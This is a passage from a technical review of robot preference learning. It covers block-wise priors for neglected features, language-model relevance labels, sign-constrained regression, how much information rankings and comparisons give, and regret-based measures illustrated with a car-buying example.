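Merker and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of a prior like those in the last section. They compared their block-wise prior, which discards what was learned poorly from the demonstrations, with the standard approach, which relies on the demonstrations for every feature.

### The block-wise prior in simulation

In both simulated tasks, a robot arm carries something over a cluttered surface. The coffee task has the four relevant features already described (laptop, person, table and cup) and four distractors, which are the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. In the stove task, the arm carries a sharp utensil. The relevant features are the distances to the stove, a person and an overhead rack, and how directly the utensil points at the person. The distractors are a sponge, a banana, a soup can and a sugar box.

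A simulated person gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the relevant features, then answered the robot's comparison queries. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the robot rated highest, scaled by the range of true rewards in the test set. The researchers tested the neglect of each feature alone and of each pair, which made 20 cases across the two tasks, and ran each case with five random seeds.

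On average, the block-wise prior beat the standard one by 13.0% after five comparisons and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four comparisons in the stove task, when the simulated person neglected both the distance to the bystander and the direction of the utensil.

Another version kept the evidence from the demonstrations unchanged and only held the irrelevant weights near zero. It did better than the standard prior but worse than the block-wise one. Knowing which features are irrelevant therefore helped, but much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. The gap between these two versions probably understates the benefit of discarding that evidence, because the block-wise prior starts by summarising the posterior as a Gaussian, which on its own made the results worse.

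Another test also kept the standard posterior but chose the questions that should reveal most about the neglected features. This didn't catch up with the block-wise prior either. Questions about those features help less if the robot starts with wrong beliefs about them.

In some coffee runs, the algorithm wrongly labeled a well-taught feature, such as the height above the table, as neglected. The robot then chose worse trajectories than it would have with the correct labels, until the comparisons had replaced the lost information.

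The simulation probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the simulated person ignored the neglected features completely. If someone pays partial attention to the bystander, their demonstrations contain some real information that flattening discards.

### The user study

Twelve people then answered comparisons in the coffee task. Each worked with both priors, with and without an explanation that named the neglected feature and asked them to focus on it. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten comparisons in which the neglected feature was the laptop and ten in which it was the person.

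Both the prior and the explanation significantly improved the reward after ten comparisons, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Measured in standard deviations of the gain between people, the effect was 1.4 for the prior alone, 1.6 for the explanation alone and 5.8 for both. The last figure is very large partly because people had little room to differ. They all started from the same simulated demonstrations, and the researchers told them all to want the mug upright, close to the table and away from the laptop and the person.

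Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The prior had no effect on workload. Participants didn't significantly prefer any of the four conditions. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations raised the reward over the first few comparisons, but the reward then declined. Each answer concerned only the neglected feature, so the estimate of its weight kept growing, and the limit of 1 on the vector's length forced the other weights to shrink. Suppose the weights for the laptop, the cup and the table are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4, for a combined length of 0.88. If the weight for the bystander, the neglected feature, grows to 0.8, the combined length of the other three can be at most 0.6, so they must shrink by about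 a third even though none of the answers concerned them.

Under the standard prior, explanations eventually led to worse results for the simulated robot than ordinary questions did, but they helped the real participants. Ten comparisons may have been too few for the harm to appear. It's also possible that real people struggle to weigh four features at once, which the simulated person did easily.

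The study did not test the hardest part of the method with people. A language model judged relevance in the simulations, but the user study used the true labels for relevant, neglected and irrelevant features. Nobody gave the demonstrations in person, and nobody had to say which direction was better or rank the features by importance.

Evidence about rankings comes from text classification. Small and colleagues report that their classifier, which uses an expert's ranking of words, outperformed both standard supervised learning and earlier methods for learning from labelled features. That is encouraging, but ranking "terrific" above "lively" is easier than ranking a laptop's safety against a bystander's.

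### Relevance judged by a language model

GPT-5.2 supplied the simulated robot's relevance labels, and the prompt made the task fairly easy. It described a fragile cup at risk of slipping and a person right next to the table, then asked whether a typical human would expect trouble if the robot ignored a given feature. It also told the model to answer "irrelevant" when in doubt. A method like this can separate features that matter to most people from those that don't, such as laptops from forks, but it can't discover that a particular person wants coffee kept away from the fruit bowl.

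The same team had already used such judgments in a method that requests more demonstrations instead of comparisons. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had the language model judge each of the eight coffee features once and dropped those it labeled irrelevant. The robot then looked for features that varied a lot between demonstrations, on the theory that people keep a feature steady when they are attending to it, and requested up to five new demonstrations focused on those features. In simulation, these requests matched or beat requests about randomly chosen features in every case. The researchers didn't test their method without the language model's filter, so how much the filter contributed is unknown.

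In another test of the requests, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the normalised reward by 0.021. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed its current best path.

Most of this difference came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. After telling someone to focus on the laptop, for example, it treated their demonstration as strong evidence about the laptop and weak evidence about everything else. Without that adjustment, the demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, much like the others. When all three groups had the adjustment, the differences between them were no longer significant. The robot benefited mainly from knowing which features each demonstration was about, which is the same kind of information that the block-wise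 prior uses.

The study also supports asking about direction. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the arm as far away as they could, while others moved it closer to demonstrate a safe working distance. Stating that "further is better" would have removed this ambiguity.

*Masked IRL* infers which inputs are relevant from a person's own instruction, such as "stay away from the laptop", so it can handle people with different preferences. Its simulated people could want more or less of each of five features, or not care, which gives 242 possible preferences. The reward model is a neural network rather than a weighted sum, and it takes 19 numbers describing positions and orientations, but the question about irrelevant inputs is the same. The soft version penalises the network whenever a change in an irrelevant input changes the reward.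 To match its accuracy, a network given the instruction but trained without this penalty needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average. The hard version, which deletes the irrelevant inputs, needed up to 33% more demonstrations than the soft version.

The hard version worked well with true labels but poorly with labels from GPT-4o, especially when there were many demonstrations. This is probably because once a wrong label has removed an input, more data can't restore it.

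How good the labels were depended on the instruction. *Masked IRL* reports these figures for simple preferences about a single object:

| Instruction | Inputs marked relevant that really were | Relevant inputs that the model found |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("stay away from the laptop") | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous ("stay away", or just "laptop") | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 using the demonstration | 71% | 88% |

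With a clear instruction, the model's only mistakes were keeping some irrelevant inputs, which wastes data but doesn't discard any relevant ones. Clarifying an ambiguous instruction removed many of these mistakes, but the model then missed slightly more of the relevant inputs.

On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, soft masking with true labels reduced regret by 59% compared with the network conditioned only on the instruction. Using the language model's labels reduced it by 45%, so labelling errors removed about a quarter of the benefit.

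### What signs alone can do

None of these robot studies tested the simplest prior, in which the analyst knows only the sign of each weight. Regression theory has a surprisingly strong result about this prior.

If there are more features than observations, ordinary least squares can fit the data perfectly, including the noise, which makes its weights unreliable. The usual remedy is the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. It finds the most probable weights under a Laplace prior, but the strength of the penalty has to be tuned. Meinshausen (2012), in *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression*, and Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, independently proved that constraining the weights to their correct signs can replace the penalty if the relationships between the features meet certain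 conditions.

First flip the features so that every true weight is zero or positive. The condition is then that

wᵀΣw ≥ ν for all non-negative weights *w* that sum to 1,

where Σ contains the average product of each pair of features, scaled so that each feature's average square is 1, and ν is a positive constant that doesn't shrink as features are added. For two features with correlation ρ and means of zero, the smallest value of the left side is (1 + ρ)/2. That is 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5, but only 0.05 for a correlation of −0.9.

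The condition works because errors in the weights of positively related features can't cancel out. Giving an irrelevant feature too much weight shifts the predictions in the same direction as the relevant features do, and no negative weight is available to offset the shift. The fit gets worse, so least squares keeps the weight small. Among the original features, those whose weights have the same sign should correlate positively with one another and negatively with those whose weights have the opposite sign.

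The result also needs a standard condition from the theory of the lasso, which keeps the relevant features distinguishable from the rest, and Meinshausen assumes that the non-zero weights aren't too small. The total absolute error in the weights is then at most proportional to

sσ√(log p / n),

for *s* relevant features out of *p*, noise of size σ and *n* observations. Irrelevant features enter only through the logarithm, so adding a thousand of them does little harm. Meinshausen illustrates this with leaks in a network. In one simulated case there were 78 internal nodes, two of them leaking, and flow readings at 22 outlets. Knowing only that a leak can't be negative was enough to find both.

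The constraint is much weaker when the features are uncorrelated. With p such features, the smallest value of wᵀΣw is 1/p, which goes to zero as p grows. Slawski and Hein show that if every true weight is zero and the data are pure noise, each estimate is zero with probability one half and positive otherwise. The sign constraint therefore removes only half of the expected squared error, and the rest still grows in proportion to the number of features.

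Sign constraints can even be useless. If an analyst lists both "distance from the laptop" and "closeness to the laptop", where one is the negative of the other, non-negative weights on the pair can produce a net weight of either sign, so constraining those two weights rules out nothing. Slawski and Hein show that something similar happens whenever some non-negative mixture of the features sums to zero in every observation. If there are also more features than observations, sign-constrained least squares will generally fit any data perfectly.

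*Oracle inequalities for sign constrained generalized linear models* (Koike and Tanoue, 2017) extended the theory to logistic regression, which has the same form as the usual model of a choice between two trajectories. Its simulations used 100 yes-or-no observations and 20 to 1,000 features, of which 3, 10 or 20 mattered. The method that used signs alone did better relative to an ordinary lasso, which had no sign information, as the correlations between features rose. It tended to beat the lasso when the correlations were close to 1 and only three features mattered.

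That is a problem for preference learning, because a comparison depends on the feature differences between two trajectories, and it reveals a trade-off only when one trajectory is better on some features and worse on others. Once every feature is oriented so that more is better, the differences in such comparisons tend to correlate negatively, as the scores of the non-dominated cars did. A robot should still ask for signs, because they rule out serious mistakes, but they shouldn't be expected to replace a prior on which features are irrelevant.

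### Few comparisons and many

The posterior includes the prior as one factor and gains another factor with each answer. In the last section, the apple's weight had a prior precision of 57.6. If each comparison adds 4 to the precision, the prior adds as much precision as about 14 comparisons, however many the person answers.

| Comparisons | Standard deviation with a flat prior | With the prior on the apple |
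|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 500 | 0.0224 | 0.0220 |

After five comparisons the prior halves the uncertainty. After 500 it makes no practical difference.

The effect of a sign constraint shrinks even faster with more data, because the constraint changes the estimate only when the data alone would have given the wrong sign. If the true weight is 0.3 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, that happens about 16% of the time. Four times as many comparisons halve the standard deviation and lower this to about 2%.

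Sparsity can keep its relative advantage for longer. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, studied the best error rate any method can guarantee when learning from *n* comparisons with *d* features. Without sparsity, the rate is proportional to d/n. If only *k* features matter, it falls to (k/n) log(d/k), even though the method isn't told which ones. Both rates shrink as 1/n, so their ratio stays the same while the gap between them narrows. Leaving constants aside, the ratio is about 22 to 1 if 10 of 1,000 features matter, but only about 3 to 1 if four of eight matter, as in the coffee task.

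In the simulations by Merker and colleagues, the lead fell only from 13.0% to 11.3% between the fifth and tenth comparisons, so ten answers did not come close to making up for a bad start. The lead must eventually shrink because the score has a maximum. Once the trajectories the robot ranks highest are nearly the best available, more accurate weights can't improve them much.

The comparisons the robot can offer also affect how quickly the standard prior catches up. In one experiment, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, the standard method still brought the knife much closer to the cat after ten comparisons than the block-wise prior did. When they had neglected the direction of the blade, even randomly chosen comparisons led to similar paths. The available trajectories pointed the knife in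 many directions, so many comparisons differed in blade direction, but few trajectories stayed clear of both the cat and the stove.

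## How far coarse answers narrow the plausible rewards

The more a person's answers narrow the set of plausible weights, the fewer comparisons a robot needs afterwards. Counting the weights that each answer rules out is an easy way to measure this narrowing, but the count can be a poor guide to how close anyone is to a decision.

### Counting the weights that remain

If there is no reason to expect any attribute to matter more than another, all n! orders of *n* attributes are equally likely, and a full ranking leaves 1/n! of the weights. Researchers often express such fractions in bits, where each bit halves the set of weights.

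| Answer | Share of weights left | Bits, 4 attributes | Bits, 7 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attribute matters most | 1/n | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| All the signs | 1/2ⁿ | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Full ranking, signs known | 1/n! | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| All the signs and a full ranking | 1/(2ⁿ·n!) | 8.6 | 19.3 |

The rows about signs assume that positive and negative weights are equally likely. Ranking n attributes leaves 1/n! of the possible weights, whether people divide a fixed total among the attributes or rate each one freely. Farber and Kappeler (2006) needed this fraction to study mechanical linkages with bars of random length in *Betti numbers of random manifolds*, and they got the same answer under both assumptions.

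A choice between two options gives at most 1 bit, and only if both answers were equally likely and the person makes no mistakes. Matching the information in a ranking of four attributes would therefore take at least five choices, and matching a ranking of seven would take at least 13. Real choices give less. The comparison about the bystander in an earlier example had an expected gain of 0.19 bits, so it would take about 24 equally informative comparisons to gain the 4.6 bits in a ranking of four. One ranking gives more information than one choice, but it also takes the person more work. Sorting four attributes can take five pairwise judgments, and any of them may be wrong.

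Naming only the best item gives much less information than putting all the items in order. Mindermann and colleagues found that this matters when a designer chooses among N candidate reward functions. Picking the best one gives at most log₂N bits, while comparing a few at a time can eventually reveal the whole order. In their simulation with 10,000 candidates, larger sets were better for the first question. But after as few as five questions about small random sets, a robot did better in new environments than when the designer chose from all the candidates at once.

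Measuring an answer by volume fails when the person says that some features are irrelevant. Someone who names the three relevant features out of ten picks one of 120 possible sets, which gives 6.9 bits. The answer also fixes seven weights at zero, leaving a three-dimensional slice of a ten-dimensional set. That slice has zero volume, so by volume the answer gives infinitely many bits. An analyst could allow for small errors, but then the result depends on the allowance. If weights run from −1 to 1 and an irrelevant one may be up to 0.05 from zero, the seven limits give 30 bits. If the allowance is 0.01, they give 47, although the person's answer is the same. Reporting the number of possible sets and the number of dimensions separately is clearer.

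### Why volume misleads

A ranking of four attributes rules out 23/24 of the weights, yet A1's weight can still be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. The corners show why. If all mixtures of the *n* corners are equally likely, a quantity with the values a₁, …, aₙ at the corners has variance

(average of aₖ² − (average of aₖ)²) / (n + 1).

Ranking the four attributes cuts the volume of possible weights 24-fold, but it cuts the standard deviation of the weight on the top-ranked attribute, A1, by only a third. Before the ranking, the corners of the region are the four vectors that give one attribute all the weight, so A1's weight is 1 at one corner and 0 at the other three. Its variance is (1/4 − 1/16)/5 = 0.0375, and its standard deviation is 0.194. After the ranking, A1's weight at the corners is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and its standard deviation is 0.130.

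| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible weights after the ranking | 0.25–1 | 0–0.5 | 0–0.33 | 0–0.25 |
| Standard deviation before | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Standard deviation after | 0.130 | 0.081 | 0.067 | 0.048 |

The analyst learns most about the lowest-ranked attribute, which usually has the least influence on the choice. The contrast grows with the number of attributes. With seven, a ranking cuts the volume of possible weights 5,040-fold but lowers the standard deviation of the top weight only from 0.124 to 0.099.

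The set of weight vectors consistent with a ranking is long and thin. The greatest distance between two possible weight vectors is √2 before the ranking and √(1 − 1/n) after it, where n is the number of attributes. With four attributes the ranked set is still 61% as long as the original, and with seven it is 65%.

If only the direction of a robot's weight vector matters, angles are a more natural measure. Knowing all the signs lowers the largest possible angle between two candidate vectors from 180° to 90°. A ranking lowers it further, to 60° with four features, 68° with seven and 72° with ten. With a ranking, the largest angle is between a vector with all its weight on the top feature and one with equal weights, and its cosine is 1/√n for n features.

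### Measuring by decisions

A buyer usually cares more about which car to buy than about the weights. Charnetski and Soland (1977), in *Multiple attribute decision making with partial information*, proposed a "comparative hypervolume criterion", which compares options by the volume of weights that favours each. They estimated the volumes by random simulation. There is also an exact formula for the volumes when the set of weights is a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart, a simplex.

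Let q₁, …, qₙ be one option's lead over another at the *n* corners. If these are all different, the share of the weights under which the first option wins is

Σ (over corners with qᵢ > 0) Π (over j ≠ i) qᵢ / (qᵢ − qⱼ).

The formula is easiest to understand when the lead is positive at only one corner, *i*. The winning region is then a smaller simplex that shares this corner. Along the edge from corner *i* to corner *j*, the lead falls steadily from qᵢ to qⱼ and reaches zero after a fraction qᵢ/(qᵢ − qⱼ) of the way. Multiplying these fractions gives the smaller simplex's share of the volume. When the lead is positive at several corners, the formula adds and subtracts such pieces.

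Farber and Kappeler give the matching formula for the share where the lead is negative. *Volume of slices and sections of the simplex in closed form* (Lasserre, 2014) derives the volume for any simplex and shows how to handle equal values at two corners, which would otherwise put a zero in the denominator. The simplest remedy is to change one value slightly.

Without a ranking, Car 3's leads over Car 2 at the four corners are 52, 8, −71 and −33. Its winning share is

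(52/44)(52/123)(52/85) + (8/−44)(8/79)(8/41) = 0.306 − 0.004 = 0.302.

With the full ranking, the leads are 52, 30, −3.7 and −11, and the share rises to 93.3%. If the analyst knows only that A1 matters most, the set of possible weights has eight corners, so the analyst computes the share for each of the six orders that start with A1 and averages the six shares.

| What the buyer has said | Weights left | Car 3 beats Car 2, fixed total | Car 3 beats Car 2, free ratings | Average loss |
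|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all | 30% | 22% | 4.0 |
| A1 matters most | 1/4 | 79% | 56% | 1.1 |
| Full ranking | 1/24 | 93% | 75% | 0.2 |
| Full ranking and w₁ ≥ 0.4 | 1/29 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The last column, which assumes a fixed total, gives the average number of points a buyer loses by taking the car with the higher average total instead of the better of the two. The car with the higher average total is Car 2 in the first row and Car 3 in the others. To calculate the loss, the analyst multiplies each term of the formula for the rejected car's winning share by that car's lead at the corresponding corner, adds the results, and divides by *n*.

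The ranking leaves the same fraction of the weights under both assumptions, but Car 3's winning share is 93% under one and 75% under the other. Free ratings produce more equal weights, which favour Car 2. An analyst who quotes a winning share should therefore say how the weights were drawn. Only the 100% in the last row holds under every distribution over the admissible weights, because Car 3 dominates Car 2 under that row's constraints.

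The last answer also shows that an answer can settle the choice without ruling out many weights. Adding w₁ ≥ 0.4 removes only 18% of the weights that the ranking allows, which is 0.3 bits of information.

### Why the first answer did most of the work

Learning that A1 matters most raised Car 3's share by 49 percentage points and removed nearly three quarters of the average loss. The rest of the ranking added another 14 points to the share. Car 3's main advantage is its 52-point lead on A1, so the choice depends mostly on A1's weight. The first answer roughly doubles A1's average weight, from 0.25 to 0.52, and lowers the others to 0.16 each. This turns Car 3's average deficit of 11 points into a lead of 11.75, which the rest of the ranking raises only to 16.8.

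The buyer's answer would have been more decisive if it had been A3, because Car 2 would then have won under every admissible weight vector. Car 3's share would have been 5% if the buyer had named A4 and 36% if the buyer had named A2.

Some evidence suggests that the top attributes often decide comparisons in other data too. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek fitted a weighted sum to predict an outcome in each of 51 data sets from fields such as medicine, business and sport. In the original, mostly numerical data, the most heavily weighted attribute on which two items differed favoured the same item as the full sum in 83% of pairs, on average.

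The first answer can fail to help with the choice. Suppose two cars tie on A1 and A4, and the first leads by 40 points on A2 but trails by 40 on A3. Each car wins under half of the possible weights. If the buyer says that A1 matters most, that gives 2 bits of information about the weights, but each car still wins under half of those that remain. If the buyer instead says only that A2 matters more than A3, that gives 1 bit, and the first car dominates the second. An analyst who already has the scores should therefore start by asking about the attributes on which the leading options differ most.

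In Şimşek's results, the signs of the weights alone settled 25% of paired comparisons on average, and the signs with an order settled 58%, including pairs that tied. The second figure ranged from 11% to 94% across the data sets. When Şimşek reduced every attribute to high or low, the averages rose to 51% and 87%.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a buyer with a shortlist. Şimşek compared all pairs of items, including many that a buyer would have discarded at once. After the buyer drops every dominated option, signs can't settle any of the remaining pairs. The order of the weights is still useful, since in the numerical data it settled roughly 44% of the pairs that signs had left open.

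Finding the best of several options is also harder than deciding which of two is better, because the best option has to beat all the others. Katsikopoulos, Egozcue and Garcia (2014), in *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice*, found that with continuous attributes, an option that passes the running-total test against all the others is common in only a minority of choice problems.

### What importance answers leave open

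Once a person has given the sign of every weight and a full order of importance, further questions about sign or order can't narrow the weights. With four features, those answers provide at most 8.6 bits. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how much more one feature matters than another. Suppose one option leads by 10 points on the more important of two attributes and trails by 15 on the other. It wins only if the first attribute has more than 1.5 times the weight of the second, and the ranking doesn't establish that. If the weights sum to 1, the option wins under 80% of the weights that fit the ranking, but a buyer with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 should choose the other one. To settle the choice, the analyst has to ask for a ratio or a trade-off, or have the person choose between options.

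A ranking also can't reveal an attribute that nobody thought to include. Mindermann and colleagues describe Alice, who is designing a flight-booking agent. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She sets weights for price and stopovers, and the agent picks the right flight from the training examples, so she never notices that she left out overnight flights. Later, the agent buys an overnight flight because it is cheaper, which even a perfect ranking of price and stopovers wouldn't have prevented.

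If overnight travel is already on the agent's list of features, a simple remedy is to ask whether each feature on the list matters. Mindermann and colleagues instead have the agent choose a question that reveals the missing preference. It offers Alice two reward functions, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight. If the feature isn't on the list, neither remedy works, and someone has to ask an open question such as "Is there anything else you would want to know about these flights?"

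When rewards are non-linear, the importance of one feature may depend on another. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot. With 20 features, 190 pairs could interact in this way, and a ranking of the features doesn't describe any of these interactions.

A ranking of weights can still identify the best option when some attributes interact. Katsikopoulos and colleagues added products of attributes to the weighted sum and proved that an option that passes the running-total test against all its rivals is still the best if each attribute is either present or absent. With continuous attributes this isn't guaranteed, but it was almost always true in their simulations. These results help little if an interaction reverses a sign, as with closeness to a person when the robot carries a knife instead of a cup.

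Choices can reveal interactions that a ranking can't express. Mindermann and colleagues asked their simulated designer only about linear rewards, yet the robot learned a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms. This was possible because the designer used the full, non-linear reward to judge the behaviour that each linear reward would produce.

### Different rewards, same choices

Even unlimited choice data may leave several rewards possible, because two rewards may produce exactly the same preferences between trajectories (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). For a linear reward, this happens when the difference between two weight vectors has no effect on any comparison the robot can offer.

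The remaining ambiguity often doesn't matter. A robot that needs only a good policy doesn't have to find the exact reward, because any reward with the same best policies will do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the ambiguity tolerance of an application. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that more data of the same kind couldn't separate lead to the same outcome in the application. The car buyer who adds w₁ ≥ 0.4 to the ranking still has infinitely many possible weight vectors, but they all lead to Car 3.

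The same ambiguity can become harmful when the application changes. A robot that hasn't learned whether the laptop or the person behind it matters can still act correctly while the laptop stays in place, but it may act wrongly once someone moves the laptop.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that if people compare short pieces of behaviour by their total reward, as is usually assumed, three kinds of ambiguity can affect the robot's best policy.

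The first arises when people never make mistakes. Suppose there are only three outcomes, A, B and C, and the person always prefers A to B and B to C. The robot can't learn from these answers whether B is better than an even chance of A or C, because they don't show how much better one outcome is than another. Occasional mistakes would help, since people make more of them when two outcomes are close in value.

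The second concerns tasks that can end early. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. Finishing in 5 steps gives −5 and wandering for 20 gives −20, so it should finish quickly. If we add 2 points to every step, the totals become 5 and 20, and the robot should wander. Comparisons between pieces of equal length come out the same under both rewards, so they can't distinguish the two, but a sign question can help. If the number of steps is a feature and the person says that taking longer is bad, other things being equal, the robot can rule out a positive weight on it.

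The third concerns how much less later rewards count than immediate ones. Neither comparisons between single steps nor a ranking of the features contains any information about this.

### When answers and choices overlap

Importance answers and choices give overlapping information when they concern the same trade-off. Asking the buyer to choose between a car that scores 100 on A1 alone and one that scores 100 on A2 alone is the same as asking which attribute matters more. If the buyer has already ranked the two attributes, the choice can only confirm the ranking or expose a mistake.

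With real options, the overlap is usually partial. If the weights share a fixed total and every combination is equally likely, there are 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether Car 2 or Car 3 is better before the buyer says anything. An error-free choice between the two cars would remove all of it. A full ranking of the attributes gives 4.6 bits about the weights but, averaged over all 24 possible orders, removes only 0.57 bits of the uncertainty about the cars. Naming the top attribute accounts for 0.39 of those 0.57 bits.

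Choices and answers about importance can each provide information that the other can't. Choices can reveal exchange rates between attributes after a ranking has narrowed the weights as far as it can. Importance answers can separate features that always vary together in the available options, or give the sign of a weight that no available comparison provides information about. Being told that a feature is irrelevant also makes later choices easier to interpret, as in the block-wise prior of Merker and colleagues.

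### Choosing a measure

Volume works best for comparing error-free answers before the options are known. It is easy to calculate for signs and rankings, but using it means treating all the weights an answer rules out as equally important.

Entropy, the measure of uncertainty in bits used earlier to choose comparisons, extends the idea to answers that may be wrong. *Entropy-optimal weight constraint elicitation with additive multi-attribute utility models* (van Valkenhoef and Tervonen, 2016) uses expected information gain to choose which pair of options to show a decision maker. Entropy also works well for tracking learning over a fixed list of candidates. Mindermann and colleagues used a million possible rewards in most of their experiments, so complete ignorance corresponds to an entropy of about 20 bits. A choice among five options gives at most 2.3 bits, so identifying the true reward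 would take at least nine answers, even with perfect questions.

But the question that reveals most about the weights may not be the best one for the decision. After the buyer has ranked the four attributes, exactly half of the remaining sets of weights give A1 at least 50% of the total. Asking whether A1's weight is at least 50% therefore yields one bit of information, the most possible for a yes-or-no question. Asking whether it is at least 40% yields only 0.69 bits, because the answer is yes for 82% of the sets. A "yes" to either question settles the choice in favour of Car 3, so the 40% question settles it 82% of the time and the 50% question only half the time.

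Angle suits a robot that will face many situations its designers can't list in advance. Suppose the true and learned weight vectors both have length 1 and are separated by an angle θ. If the robot picks the best option under the learned weights, its regret is at most

2 sin(θ/2) × D,

where D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two options. This holds because the learned weights never rate the truly best option above the chosen one, so any regret must come from the difference between the two weight vectors, whose length is 2 sin(θ/2).

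The bound holds for any set of options, but the actual regret may be far smaller. In the car example, equal weights are 31° from the buyer's true weights and lead to Car 2, with a regret of 13.6 points. Putting all the weight on A1 is further from the true weights, at 47°, but leads to Car 3, with no regret.

Basu and colleagues scored their simulated car driver on four measures: the probability it gave to the true weights, the probability it gave to all weights within about 26° of them, how closely its most probable weights pointed in the true direction, and its regret in test situations. With error-free answers, asking which feature explained a preference improved all four, but the statistical evidence was much stronger for the probability of the true weights than for the direction of the most probable weights. The probability of the true weights can be low even when learning has gone well.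 In one case where simulated people could skip questions they were unsure about, the true weights had a probability of only 1.6% after 40 questions, while all weights within 26° of them had a total probability of about 80%. Such a posterior gives a robot a roughly correct estimate of what the person wants but leaves the exact weights very uncertain.

Regret is the best guide to when to stop asking questions, because it measures how much value the person could lose. After the buyer's full ranking, choosing Car 3 loses 0.2 points on average and 11 at most. The average depends on how likely each weight vector is, so a cautious buyer should also consider the maximum.

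Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true weights, so researchers can't calculate the angle to them or the actual regret. Basu and colleagues therefore asked ten people to compare the driving produced by two sets of learned weights. In 74% of the comparisons, people preferred the driving from the weights learned with the extra questions about features.
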